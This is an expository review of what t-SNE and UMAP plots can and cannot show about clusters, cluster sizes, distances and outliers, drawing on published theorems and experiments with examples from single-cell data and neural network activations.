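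These results concern individual neighbourhoods, not whether whole groups stay apart on the plot. They are compatible with earlier proofs that t-SNE separates clusters that are far enough apart in the full space. They do not settle what happens when the data lie close to a low-dimensional surface, or what share of the neighbourhoods a plot could preserve if it didn't have to preserve them all.

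## What visible clusters in t-SNE and UMAP prove

A gap between two groups on a PCA plot proves that they are separate in the full space, but a gap on a t-SNE or UMAP plot does not. Mathematicians have proved that sufficiently round and well-separated clusters in the data will appear on a t-SNE plot. However, data with much weaker clusters, or with none, can produce the same picture.

### When t-SNE is sure to show clusters

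Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed t-SNE's early exaggeration phase, with $\alpha$ as the factor that multiplies the affinities. Their theorem has three conditions:

- Any two members of a cluster with $m$ points have an affinity of at least $1/(10nm)$, where $n$ is the total number of points.
- For each point in the cluster, $\alpha$ times the step size $h$ times the point's total affinity to its own cluster lies between 0.01 and 0.9.
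- All points start inside a small square around the origin, from −0.01 to 0.01 on each axis.

The cluster then shrinks exponentially on the plot until its diameter is at most

$$c\,h\Big(\alpha\sum_{j\text{ in other clusters}}p_{ij}+\frac1n\Big),$$

where $c$ is a constant, roughly 10 for well-clustered data. The sum is the affinity that leaks out of the cluster. If almost none does, the cluster contracts to a dot, and if a lot does, the bound is too loose to mean anything. By their estimate, the usual settings ($\alpha=12$ and $h=200$) meet the second condition for up to about 20,000 points.

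This doesn't stop two clusters from shrinking to the same dot. Linderman and Steinerberger argued that a random start makes that extremely unlikely, but, as Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, point out, they did not prove it. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, supplied a proof under stricter conditions. There must be a number $\gamma>0$, and a number $b$ for each cluster, such that:

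- *The clusters are round.* The squared distance between any two members is at least $b/(1+\gamma)$, and each member has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of $b$.
- *They are well separated.* The squared distance between points from different clusters is at least $1+\gamma\log n$ times the larger of their two values of $b$.
- *They are few and not too small.* The number of clusters $k$ is much less than $n^{1/5}$, and each has at least a tenth of the average number of points.

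With 10,000 points and $\gamma=0.1$, squared distances between clusters must be at least $1.92b$, so the distances themselves must be at least about $1.4\sqrt{b}$. The limit on the number of clusters is tight, since $10{,}000^{1/5}$ is about 6.3. If the conditions hold, then with at least 99% probability, every point ends up at least twice as far from any point in another cluster as from any point in its own.

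The proof compares how fast each cluster shrinks with how fast the cluster centres move. A random start puts the centres at least about $1/(k^2\sqrt n)$ apart. They then drift very slowly, because clusters barely attract each other, while the points within each cluster move together quickly. The clusters therefore become tiny before their centres can meet.

t-SNE can separate round Gaussian clusters with standard deviation 1 in $d$ dimensions when their centres are only about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring constants and logarithms. In 4,096 dimensions, $d^{1/4}$ is 8, while a typical point is 64 from its own centre. A random linear projection needs a separation on the scale of 64. Arora and colleagues also considered two Gaussians with the same centre, one 1.5 to 10 times as wide as the other. Early exaggeration makes the narrower one visible as a cluster, although no hyperplane can separate the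 two.

These guarantees do not quite cover the plots people publish. The theorem by Arora and colleagues requires an exaggeration factor $\alpha$ much larger than 3,700 for 10,000 points in two clusters, while standard software uses 12. It also describes the layout at the end of early exaggeration, before the normal phase rearranges the points. In Li and Mossel's experiments, the layouts before and after the normal phase differed considerably, and the clusters were tighter before it.

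Linderman and Steinerberger reason from the plot back to the data at one point, where they write that if the data are clustered and t-SNE with a large $\alpha$ shows $k$ clusters, then the data have exactly $k$ clusters. But this assumes that the data are clustered, which is usually what the researcher wants to find out.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE plots can't settle that question, at least if "clustered" means compact. Their argument depends on one property of the affinities. Suppose we add the same constant $C$ to the squared distance between every two points. The affinity of $x_j$ as seen from $x_i$ becomes

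$$\frac{e^{-(\|x_i-x_j\|^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-(\|x_i-x_k\|^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}
=\frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\;e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}} .$$

The factor $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$ appears in every term, so it cancels and leaves the original affinity. This is true for every width $\sigma_i$, so the search for the width that matches the chosen perplexity ends at the same value as before.

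For example, a point might have two neighbours at squared distances of 1 and 4. With $\sigma_i=1$, their affinities are 0.82 and 0.18. Adding 100 to both squared distances gives 101 and 104 and leaves the affinities unchanged, but the farther neighbour goes from being twice as far away as the nearer one to only 1.015 times as far.

We can construct points with these shifted distances by giving each original point its own new coordinate, equal to $\sqrt{C/2}$ for that point and 0 for all others. Any two points then differ in two of the new coordinates, which adds $C/2+C/2=C$ to their squared distance. Any $n$ points fit in $n-1$ dimensions, so 1,000 activations with these shifted distances fit in 4,096 coordinates.

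The shift can destroy compactness. Suppose points in the same group are 1 apart and points in different groups are 10 apart, with two groups in total. The silhouette score is 0.9. After adding 10,000 to every squared distance, the distances are 100.005 within a group and 100.499 between groups, and the score is 0.005. The affinities are the same, so t-SNE would draw the same plot from the same starting positions.

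Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset, any grouping of its points with a silhouette score $S$, and any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is another dataset with a score of $\epsilon S$ and the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity. A plot is possible if the forces on all its points balance, so the program could stop there. Even a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data whose score is as close to zero as we like.

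Multiplying all distances by the same number doesn't change the affinities either, because the widths scale in proportion. We can therefore add a huge constant and then shrink everything until all distances are close to 1 and the points nearly form a regular simplex. This means that points arbitrarily close to a simplex can produce every plot t-SNE can produce, and that two datasets with nearly identical distances can give any two of those plots.

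Bergam and colleagues perturbed 200 points while keeping the squared distance between every pair within 1% of 1, and different perturbations gave strikingly different plots. They designed the perturbations to produce those plots, so the experiment doesn't show that random noise would produce such clusters. But differences of this size are ordinary in high-dimensional data. Squared distances between points of independent noise in 768 dimensions vary by about 5%.

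### An impostor for single-cell data

Bergam and colleagues also built an "impostor" for a real dataset, PBMC3k, which has 2,638 blood cells in 50 dimensions after preprocessing. They divided the squared distances between cells by the largest one, multiplied the results by a small number $\epsilon$ and added 1, which left every squared distance between 1 and $1+\epsilon$. They then used classical multidimensional scaling to turn the new distances into points.

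The t-SNE plots of the real cells and the impostor were hard to tell apart. But a heat map of the distances between the real cells had distinct blocks, while the impostor's was much more uniform. The impostor's silhouette score was also much lower. In *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)*, Verma uses the two t-SNE plots to quiz a lecture audience, and repeats the quiz with the Iris flower measurements, which also have an almost equidistant impostor.

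A PCA plot of an impostor would also show the same groups. Adding $C$ to the squared distances adds $C/2n$ to the variance along every principal component, which stretches the plot's axes but doesn't otherwise change the pattern of the points. The explained variance would distinguish the impostor from the original data, but a t-SNE plot comes with no comparable number. As the distances become equal, the share of variance in the first two components falls towards $2/(n-1)$, or 0.08% for 2,638 cells.

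Many researchers run PCA first and give t-SNE only the leading components, often 50. This makes the invariance inexact, because the shift makes the variances of those components more equal, so weak components count for more in the affinities. Bergam and colleagues tested this with 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. They still found series of datasets with similar plots but very different silhouette scores, so PCA doesn't remove the problem.

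UMAP does not have this exact invariance because it subtracts the nearest neighbour's distance from *unsquared* distances, so only a constant added to those would leave its graph unchanged. Adding a constant to the squared distances keeps the same neighbours but changes the weights slightly. For a point with three neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 1, 0.41 and 0.17 before a very large shift and 1, 0.46 and 0.13 after it. When Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on the single-cell data and the impostor, the plots had much the same clusters but in different positions. Damrich and Hamprecht had already shown that the exact weights hardly affect a UMAP plot.

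UMAP was also very unstable on the 200 nearly equidistant points. These findings are only experimental, and Verma notes that there are no theoretical results of this kind for UMAP.

### What the impostor keeps

The strongest reply to these results is that the impostor still has structure. Adding a constant to every squared distance preserves their order, so each cell's nearest neighbour in the real data is also its nearest neighbour in the impostor. The clusters on the plot are real groups of neighbours, even if their members are hardly closer to one another than to cells outside the group.

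Some of the four meanings of "cluster" therefore still apply after the shift. The hop test for a gap depends only on the order of the distances, so its result doesn't change. In the example with distances of 100.005 and 100.499, hops shorter than 100.2 still connect the points within each group and never cross between groups. Linearly separable groups also stay separable, because a hyperplane can give the new coordinates zero weight. Only compactness is lost, and t-SNE plots exaggerate compactness by drawing tight islands with wide spaces between them.

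The invariance can be useful. In the earlier example of two groups in 768 dimensions with a silhouette score of 0.03, noise adds about 1,536 to every squared distance, while the separation between the groups adds only 100. t-SNE cancels out the shared 1,536, leaving a difference of 100 against random variations of about 78, which is much easier to detect than in the raw distances.

Bergam and colleagues accept this point and cite earlier work on it. In one experiment, they used t-SNE to plot two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances between points became nearly equal, but the plots still looked much the same. So when a t-SNE plot shows clusters but the silhouette score in the full space is close to zero, the plot may have magnified a trivial difference, or the score may be low because noise obscured a real one.

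### Continuous data broken into islands

t-SNE and UMAP can separate points that are neighbours in the original data, so separate clusters on a plot may not be separate in the data. In *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, Haridas and Murray (2026) ran t-SNE at a perplexity of 5 on 2,000 points spread uniformly along a straight line in three dimensions. The plots showed many separate pieces, and the locations of the breaks depended on the starting positions. A reader who didn't know the source of the data could easily have mistaken the pieces for clusters.

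The other tests used surfaces. With a flat 20-by-20 grid and a perplexity of 4, two of nine random starts twisted the grid into two well-separated parts, and all nine had smaller splits. The Swiss roll, a rolled-up sheet, also split at a perplexity of 13. These settings are at or near the low end of the usual range, so only a few neighbours constrained each point's position.

The breaks could come from the loss that t-SNE minimises or from the search for its minimum. Leaving out a constant that depends only on the data, Haridas and Murray report a loss of −5.482 for the line from a random start and −5.476 from a PCA start. The random start reached a slightly lower loss, although its plot kept the line together less well. If the points are evenly spaced, placing them one unit apart on an unbroken straight line gives about −5.7, which is better than either run. Haridas and Murray report only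 −1.12 for an unbroken straight line, but they drew it at its original, very small size, so that figure doesn't show that the loss favours broken lines.

The breaks therefore raise the loss in this case, but only slightly. Cutting that line in half and moving the cut ends 50 units apart raises the loss by less than 0.005, because only a few pairs of neighbours straddle the cut and their attraction term grows only with the logarithm of their distance. Once the two halves have drifted apart, joining them would barely lower the loss, and other points are often in the way.

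Calder, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization*, studied t-SNE as the number of points goes to infinity. They proved that when the data and the plot both have one dimension, exactly one smooth layout minimises the limiting loss, but infinitely many layouts with jumps achieve the same loss if its definition is extended to cover them. When the data have more dimensions than the plot, the limiting loss may have no minimum. Haridas and Murray argue that rotationally symmetric data have infinitely many distinct layouts in which the forces balance, some of them with false clusters, but their main theorem depends on two unproved conjectures.

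Linderman and Steinerberger also saw t-SNE tangle a line and a Swiss roll at the default settings. But early exaggeration alone put the points of both shapes in the right order when $\alpha$ was at least about a tenth of the number of points and the step size was correspondingly small. UMAP can be just as sensitive to details. Draganov and Dohn added 10 and then 20 extra points to a Swiss roll, all exactly on its surface. The UMAP plot changed a lot each time, while the plots from PCA and Isomap stayed the same.

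In one example from the review by de Bodt and colleagues, brain organoid cells that develop gradually appeared as separate clusters. To a researcher who didn't know the cells' ages, the plot would suggest distinct cell types where there was partly a single process at different stages. The review's table of methods lists t-SNE and UMAP for visualising clusters, and recommends others, such as Isomap and PHATE, for continuous structure.

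t-SNE and UMAP plots of genetic data can hide mixed ancestry. A person with ancestors from two populations has a genome that is roughly a weighted average of the two. PCA is linear, so it places the person between the populations, at about the same weighted average. t-SNE and UMAP place people mainly by their nearest neighbours, so if most of those come from one population, the plot can show the person inside that group with no sign of the other ancestry. Similarly, a language model's activations for a prompt that mixes two languages or topics could appear deep inside one cluster.

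### A network that decodes radio signals

*Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (Tuononen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the apparent number of clusters in neural network activations can depend on UMAP. The researchers examined DeepRx, a network that recovers transmitted data from noisy radio signals. For each input, they summarised the distribution of activations in every channel of a layer. They then used HDBSCAN to look for dense groups of inputs. HDBSCAN leaves points outside dense regions unclustered.

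One study of a neural-network radio receiver found no strong clusters. When the researchers tuned HDBSCAN to leave out as few inputs as possible, nearly everything fell into one large cluster, and two measures of cluster quality were close to zero. Two-dimensional UMAP plots of the same data, used only for illustration, showed a continuous band ordered by signal-to-noise ratio. This makes sense for a radio receiver, because signals degrade gradually and traditional receivers also adapt to them gradually.

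So UMAP doesn't turn every continuum into separate clusters. But the shape of the band depended on how the data was prepared. The original way of summarising the activations produced a single path, while the researchers' improved version produced two, which joined where the signal was weakest. Tuononen and colleagues suggest that the paths split because the type of simulated radio channel matters more when the signal is strong. A reader who saw only the second plot might instead think that the network handles strong signals in two different ways.

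Running UMAP before HDBSCAN made the results much less stable and usually produced more clusters and more unclustered inputs. The raw activations gave the most extreme results. Without UMAP, HDBSCAN left every input unclustered. After UMAP reduced the activations to 15 dimensions, HDBSCAN sometimes assigned every input to a cluster, but the outcome varied erratically with the layer and the settings.

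Tuononen and colleagues suspected that UMAP was distorting the data in ways that occasionally helped the clustering, and stopped using it for this purpose. Their results don't prove that the extra clusters were false, because HDBSCAN works poorly in very high dimensions and could have missed real groups in the raw activations. But real groups should not appear and disappear with small changes in settings, and there was no sign of them in the summarised activations.

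### Can people pick out the worse network?

Researchers often use these plots to judge whether a network has learned useful features, assuming that a better network will show better-separated classes. Draganov and Dohn list 45 articles that use t-SNE or UMAP to examine what a network has learned. They tested the assumption informally on their colleagues, using a VGG11 image classifier that they had trained slowly on handwritten digits.

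Draganov and Dohn made t-SNE and UMAP plots of the activations in the last convolutional layer at four points during training. At three of these points the network classified more than 90% of the digits correctly, and at the fourth only 72%. They then asked people in their department which of the four had the low accuracy. About half got it right.

Guessing would give 25%, so the plots may have helped a little, but the paper doesn't report how many people took part. About half of the participants chose a network that was at least 18 percentage points more accurate than the one they were looking for. Measuring each network's accuracy would have given the right answer every time.

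## Sizes, distances and outliers in t-SNE and UMAP plots

People who judge a network from a t-SNE or UMAP plot usually look at how tight a group is, how far it lies from the next one, and which points stand apart. Distances on these plots give neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true distances, whereas a distance on a PCA plot is at least a lower bound. The size of a group and the isolation of a single point are no more reliable.

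### Cluster size

t-SNE fits a separate width $\sigma_i$ to each point's surroundings, which removes differences in spread between groups. If one group is an exact copy of another, enlarged ten times, and the two are far apart, both the widths and the distances are ten times greater in the larger group. The affinities are therefore the same in both groups, and t-SNE has no basis for drawing one larger than the other. UMAP also rescales distances around each point, with the same result.

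*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) applies t-SNE to two Gaussian groups, one 10 times as spread out as the other. The two groups look about the same size in the t-SNE plots. The original points already lay in a plane, so the loss of dimensions can't explain the change in relative size.

Because t-SNE evens out density, the area of a group on the plot tends to reflect how many points it has. If a researcher collects 900 English prompts and 100 Finnish ones, the English group will probably be much larger, however the model represents the two languages.

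By evening out cluster sizes, t-SNE can also produce shapes that aren't in the data. Wattenberg and his co-authors placed two groups of 75 points around the same centre in 50 dimensions, one 50 times as tight as the other. At a perplexity of 30, the plot correctly showed the tight group inside the loose one, but far too large. At a perplexity of 50, the outer group became a ring, which a reader could easily mistake for a one-dimensional structure. The ring appeared because all the outer points are about equally far from the inner group.

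The widths $\sigma_i$, which the program computes but doesn't plot, still contain the information about spread. Colouring each point by its $\sigma_i$ would show which groups are spread out.

### Distance between clusters

Wattenberg and colleagues tested how t-SNE shows distances between groups, using three Gaussian groups of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At low perplexities the three groups looked equally far apart. A perplexity of 50 gave a good impression of the true arrangement. At 100 the arrangement was still right, but one group looked much smaller than the others. When they repeated the test with 200 points per group, none of the perplexities they tried showed the distances well.

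Whether t-SNE can capture which groups are near each other depends on how the perplexity compares with the group size. Each point in a group of 50 has 49 neighbors within the group. If the perplexity is well below 49, practically all of the point's affinity can go to those neighbors, which leaves t-SNE with no information about which of the other groups is nearer. At a perplexity of 50, some affinity has to go to points outside the group, and most of that goes to the nearest group. If the group is tight, moving about 0.3% of the affinity outside it is enough to reach this perplexity. With 200 points per group, the same thing happens only at a perplexity of around 200.

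Studies of activations usually use a perplexity below this threshold. With 1,000 prompts in each of ten languages, the perplexity would have to be near 1,000, but typical values are 5 to 50. Kobak and Berens (2019) explain in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* that fast versions of t-SNE, which are widely used, keep only a limited number of neighbours for each point, three times the perplexity, and set all other affinities to zero. At a perplexity of 30, each point keeps 90 neighbours, so if the ten languages are well separated, every affinity between points from different languages is exactly zero.

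When no attraction acts between two groups of points, t-SNE has no optimal distance between them. The repulsion never quite reaches zero, so moving the groups farther apart always lowers the loss a little. The gap between them on the finished plot therefore depends partly on when the program stopped. De Bodt and colleagues advise leaving tick marks off such plots, because they suggest that distances can be measured.

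### Where the overall arrangement comes from

The starting positions largely determine where the islands go if the affinities don't. In single-cell biology, Becht and colleagues had argued that UMAP preserves the overall structure of data better than t-SNE and gives more consistent results. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, pointed out that this comparison had started t-SNE from random positions but UMAP from Laplacian eigenmaps, a spectral method that already gives a rough overall layout. They ran each program from both kinds of starting position on the same three datasets, of 320,000 to 820,000 cells. In each entry of the table, the first number is the correlation between plotted and true distances, and the second measures how well plots of subsamples agreed with the plot of the whole dataset.

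| Dataset | t-SNE, random start | t-SNE, PCA start | UMAP, random start | UMAP, spectral start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.32 / 0.29 | 0.59 / 0.95 | 0.41 / 0.24 | 0.70 / 0.94 |
| Second | 0.36 / 0.33 | 0.66 / 0.98 | 0.38 / 0.21 | 0.57 / 0.98 |
| Third | 0.18 / 0.06 | 0.28 / 0.92 | 0.14 / 0.22 | 0.30 / 0.49 |

Starting from informative rather than random positions raised the average correlation from about 0.3 to about 0.5 for both t-SNE and UMAP, while switching between the methods made little difference. In a simpler test on 7,000 points sampled from a slightly noisy circle, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP a torn web when started from random positions. Both produced a circle when given an informative start.

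The third dataset also shows that a repeatable plot can be inaccurate. Starting from PCA, t-SNE arranged subsamples of those cells almost the same way every time (0.92), but the plotted distances correlated only 0.28 with the true distances. PCA gives nearly the same starting layout for every large subsample, so agreement between runs mostly reflects that shared start and is little evidence that the arrangement is accurate.

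### What a PCA start can and cannot do

Kobak and Berens measured the benefit of starting t-SNE from PCA on 15,500 artificial points in 50 dimensions, from fifteen types in three broad classes. From a random start, t-SNE showed all fifteen types but placed the isolated ones arbitrarily. On average, only 23% of each type's four nearest types in the full space were still among its four nearest on the plot, compared with 100% on a PCA plot. Starting t-SNE from PCA markedly raised its percentage and did not change the share of points' nearest neighbours that were preserved.

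A PCA start puts structure into the plot that t-SNE did not find. Kobak and Berens argue that a random start does too, since the arrangement then depends on the random seed. That is a good reason to prefer a PCA start, but the overall arrangement then comes mostly from PCA. A reader who wants to know about it could look at the PCA plot, where the explained variance gives some idea of how much is missing.

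Starting from PCA doesn't preserve PCA's distances either. The usual procedure shrinks the first two components until the first has a standard deviation of 0.0001, so the program begins with all the points in practically one spot, and only their relative positions can carry over. The start also lacks any arrangement that the first two components miss. This is a serious limit for data like the Wikipedia paragraphs, where those two components explain 6.6% of the variance.

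Rare groups are especially likely to be misplaced. In a set of 27,499 cells from the mouse retina, Kobak and Berens found that a few small, very distinct cell types ended up in the middle of the plot instead of at the edge. A small group adds little variance, so PCA may not separate it from the rest. Their method worsened this by combining the usual perplexity of 30 with a second perplexity of 1% of the sample size, here 275. In a group of 50 cells, a perplexity of 275 forces at least a fifth of each cell's affinity onto cells outside the group, which pulls the group towards cells it has little in common with.

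A PCA start can also be the wrong choice for UMAP. *Generalizable Spectral Embedding with an Application to UMAP* (2025) tested UMAP on nonlinear shapes whose correct layout was known. UMAP kept the overall structure from a spectral start but lost it from a PCA start, sometimes splitting a single cluster. In *ActUp* (2023), neither t-SNE nor UMAP could unroll a Swiss roll of 10,000 points without the spectral start. UMAP consistently did poorly from random starts in *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020), even after tuning. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) offers an explanation: the spectral layout is already close to the best solution of a simplified version of UMAP's loss, and the later steps mostly adjust local detail.

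### Neighbours against distances

De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets, initializing t-SNE with PCA and UMAP with a spectral embedding. In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of a point's ten nearest neighbours that are still among its ten nearest on the plot. The second is the correlation between plotted and true distances. Metric scaling is the form of multidimensional scaling that tries to reproduce all pairwise distances.

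| Dataset | PCA | Metric scaling | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse brain cells | 0.02 / 0.92 | 0.04 / 0.88 | 0.46 / 0.45 | 0.25 / 0.53 |
| Brain organoid cells | 0.02 / 0.88 | 0.04 / 0.89 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.21 / 0.64 |
| Human genotypes | 0.04 / 0.83 | 0.04 / 0.70 | 0.20 / 0.68 | 0.14 / 0.46 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 0.00 / 0.32 | 0.00 / 0.63 | 0.26 / 0.27 | 0.08 / 0.23 |

t-SNE kept the most neighbours on every dataset, and PCA and metric scaling kept distances best. But even t-SNE lost more than half of each point's nearest neighbours, so two adjacent dots on a t-SNE plot are often not close neighbours in the data. The two sets of cells also flatter PCA a little, because the reviewers had already reduced them to 50 principal components and measured the true distances there.

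PCA's lead on distances depends on the measure. Correlation gives most weight to the large distances, which PCA reproduces well. The reviewers also calculated how much the ratio of plotted to true distance varies from pair to pair. On that measure, t-SNE did better than PCA on all four datasets (0.19 against 0.34 for the mouse brain cells, where lower is better), and metric scaling did best on all four. PCA does badly because it puts some distant points on nearly the same spot, which makes their ratio close to zero. So a PCA plot is good for judging the broad layout, but not whether two particular points are close.

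### A limit on how isolated a point can look

Often, a researcher most wants to find a single activation far from all the others. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can't show how extreme such a point is. They measure its isolation by the widest gap between two parallel hyperplanes that each separate it from all the other points. The outlier number $\alpha$ is the width of this gap divided by the largest distance between any two of the other points, or by 1 if that distance is less than 1.

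The theorem says that in any stationary t-SNE layout, one where the forces on all points balance,

$$\alpha\le 3.266+o(1),$$

where the last term vanishes as the number of points grows. It is already small at 100 points, where the limit is 3.30. The limit is the same for any data and any perplexity. An activation a million diameters from the rest still can't appear more than about 3.3 diameters away.

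The reason is a mismatch between the two sets of affinities. In the data, every point's own affinities add up to 1, however far away its neighbours are. After the averaging that van der Maaten and Hinton introduced so that outliers would influence the layout, the outlier $x_0$ has a total affinity of

$$\sum_i p_{0i}=\frac{1+\sum_i p_{0|i}}{2n}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2n}.$$

On the plot, affinity depends on actual distance. If the outlier is at least $\gamma$ from every other point, and the others have diameter $\beta$, then

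$$\sum_i q_{0i}\ \le\ \frac{1}{2+(n-2)\,\dfrac{1+\gamma^2}{1+\beta^2}} .$$

With $\beta=10$ and $\gamma=50$, the total on the plot is at most about $0.04/n$, while the total in the data is at least $0.5/n$. If the other points are at roughly equal distances from the outlier, attraction is therefore over twelve times as strong as repulsion, and the outlier moves inwards. The two totals cannot balance until it is about 1.4 diameters away. The proven limit is higher because the proof must also cover points at different distances and in different directions.

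The theorem shows that a t-SNE plot can't distinguish a moderate outlier from an extreme one. It doesn't show that t-SNE hides outliers, because a point three diameters from everything else would still be obvious. In their experiments, though, Bergam and colleagues seldom saw $\alpha$ above 0.2 on t-SNE plots, and sometimes the outlier landed among the other points, with $\alpha=0$. They have no matching theorem for UMAP, but in their tests it also hid distant outliers, often deep inside a cluster, whereas t-SNE tended to leave them at the edge.

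### Fraudulent transactions

Bergam and colleagues compared how PCA and t-SNE show outliers, using a dataset of financial transactions with 30 features each. Fraudulent transactions made up 0.17% of the dataset. They plotted a sample of 5,050 transactions, including 50 frauds. PCA separated most of the frauds from the ordinary transactions, while t-SNE mixed the two together.

All the frauds had $\alpha>0$ relative to the ordinary transactions in the full data, but this is weak evidence that they were unusual, because nearly every point in a round 30-dimensional Gaussian cloud would also have $\alpha>0$. A typical point in such a cloud is 5.4 standard deviations from the centre, while the most extreme of 5,000 other points reaches only about 3.7 in that direction. The PCA plot is better evidence, because the frauds stood out there and a gap on a PCA plot means there is also a gap in the full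 data.

t-SNE can hide outliers that would dominate a PCA plot. When Bergam and colleagues added 1, 10 and then 100 distant outliers to two Gaussian clusters, the outliers dominated the PCA plot, as a language model's huge first-token activations can. t-SNE kept the clusters visible and placed the outliers among them. The researchers also plotted 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each turned into a vector by the language model RoBERTa, and added 1,100 far outliers. The topics stayed as distinct on the t-SNE plot as before. This helps someone studying topics, but the plot wouldn't show that a third of the points were far from every article.

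### Looking for rare activations

t-SNE and UMAP plots are unreliable for finding the few prompts on which a model does something unusual. A single such prompt will probably sit at the edge of an ordinary cluster or inside one, and the plots are not much more reliable for a small group. If ten unusual prompts are close together, each has only nine unusual neighbours. In t-SNE at a perplexity of 30, with software that keeps 90 neighbours per point, over a quarter of each prompt's affinity must then go to ordinary prompts. In UMAP with 15 neighbours per point, at least six must be ordinary. The group may still form a visible clump, but its position is a poor guide to how unusual it is.

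PCA is better at showing outliers only when they are very extreme. One activation at a distance $L$ from the mean of $T$ others adds about $L^2/T$ to the variance in its direction. In the earlier example with five nuisance directions of variance 100, an outlier among 1,000 prompts would need to be about 316 from the mean for an axis of the plot to line up with it, while a typical prompt is 68 from the mean. A less extreme outlier would stay hidden unless it lay along an axis already shown.

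Finding outliers doesn't require a t-SNE or UMAP plot. One line of code can compute the distance from each activation to its tenth-nearest neighbour in the full space. Sorting the prompts by this distance, largest first, puts isolated activations and isolated groups of up to ten near the top of the list. Larger groups need a larger neighbour count.

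## What the absence of clusters in t-SNE and UMAP means

Data that t-SNE draws as a single blob can still contain clusters. Although t-SNE can break continuous data, such as a straight line, into islands, it can also fail to keep separate groups apart. This has happened on several large datasets, and adding a single point can be enough to cause it.

### Five datasets without visible clusters

In *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) present five datasets that they consider clearly clustered but that t-SNE draws without clear clusters. They judged clustering from the table of affinities between points, with rows and columns sorted by group. If most of the high affinities fall in square blocks along the diagonal, points mostly have neighbours in their own group. All five tables had such blocks. They then ran t-SNE for 10,000 steps, ten times the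 software's default.

A companion paper, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Cluster Embedding*, reports how UMAP did on the same data.

| Dataset | Points | Dimensions | t-SNE plot | UMAP plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle records | 58,000 | 9 | a diamond of many small groups | many small groups |
| Data from ten engines | 126,701 | 22 | a diamond of many small groups | ten separate engines |
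| Forest radar | 120,024 | 8,192 | a diamond of many small groups | no clusters |
| Flow cytometry (single cells) | 1,000,000 | 17 | nearly a single ball | several clusters, barely visible |
| Simulated particle collisions | 11,000,000 | 28 | a hairball | several clusters |

In the first three t-SNE plots, the large groups broke into small pieces that filled each plot evenly. A reader might conclude that the data had hundreds of tiny clusters or none, and either conclusion would be wrong if the large groups are real.

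### Tuning and better optimisation

Yang and colleagues tried to fix the plots of the three smallest datasets. They varied the perplexity from 10 to 150 and made the tails of t-SNE's similarity curve lighter, but the major clusters still didn't appear.

They also tried two other optimisers on t-SNE's loss, which usually found layouts with a lower loss. One reached the lowest loss on all three datasets, but its plots still showed only small pieces. Large clusters did appear with their own method, SCE, which weakens the repulsion once linked points have come together. SCE's layouts had a higher t-SNE loss than t-SNE's own layouts on all three datasets. This suggests that the problem is the loss, and that running t-SNE for longer wouldn't solve it.

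Neighbourhood size probably explains much of this. The 126,701 points come from ten engines, or roughly 12,700 points per engine, and a perplexity of 30 links each point to about 0.2% of its own group. Only long chains of neighbours hold the group together, while every point repels every other. Raising the perplexity to 150 increases the share to only 1.2%.

Strengthening the attraction between points does not reliably reveal missing clusters. When the team kept t-SNE's exaggeration at 12 throughout the run, some clusters appeared in the shuttle and engine data, but others broke into fragments. The radar data fragmented more severely.

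The companion paper also reports a study in which people used a slider to choose the balance of attraction and repulsion, with 340 answers for each of four datasets. The median choice had weaker repulsion than t-SNE on all four. But the instructions were to find a better view of the clusters, so participants would probably have preferred plots with visible clusters whether or not the data had any.

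### Are the missing clusters real?

The block test is weaker than it looks, because continuous data can pass it too. Yang and colleagues drew the group boundaries by hand on SCE's plots, then used those groups to sort the table of affinities. The test is not circular, since the table doesn't depend on the plot.

For example, suppose 10,000 points are evenly spaced on a line, each is linked to its 30 nearest neighbours, and the line is cut into ten equal segments. Fewer than 1% of the links cross a cut, so the sorted table has ten clear blocks even though the line has no gaps. Blocks show that most points are in the same group as their neighbours, but not that there is empty space between the groups.

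The engine data are the most convincing of the five cases because the ten engines are known independently of the plot, and UMAP separated them while t-SNE didn't. The radar data also have known classes, but UMAP showed no clusters there either.

### Which conditions real data break

Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE shows clusters when the data meets certain conditions, so if t-SNE fails to show clusters that exist, the data does not meet at least one of those conditions. One of Linderman and Steinerberger's conditions is a minimum affinity between every two members of a cluster. At a perplexity of 30, Yang and colleagues found that 90% of within-cluster pairs fell below this minimum in the shuttle data, 83% in the engine data and 91% in the radar data. At a perplexity of 500, about half of the pairs still fell below it.

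This condition requires every pair of points in a cluster to have an affinity above zero. A cluster of $m$ points has $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, but software that keeps only 90 neighbours per point gives at most $90m$ of them an affinity above zero. It therefore can't meet the condition for any cluster of more than 181 points.

Arora and colleagues' theorem requires round, well-separated clusters. Two nearly identical activations in the same cluster violate the roundness condition, because the theorem limits how close any two members can be. Raising the tolerance $\gamma$ relaxes that limit but requires more separation. With 10,000 points and $\gamma=100$, squared distances between clusters would have to be about 920 times the typical squared distance within them. Yang and colleagues tried values of $\gamma$ from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$ on nine datasets, and none met both requirements at any value.

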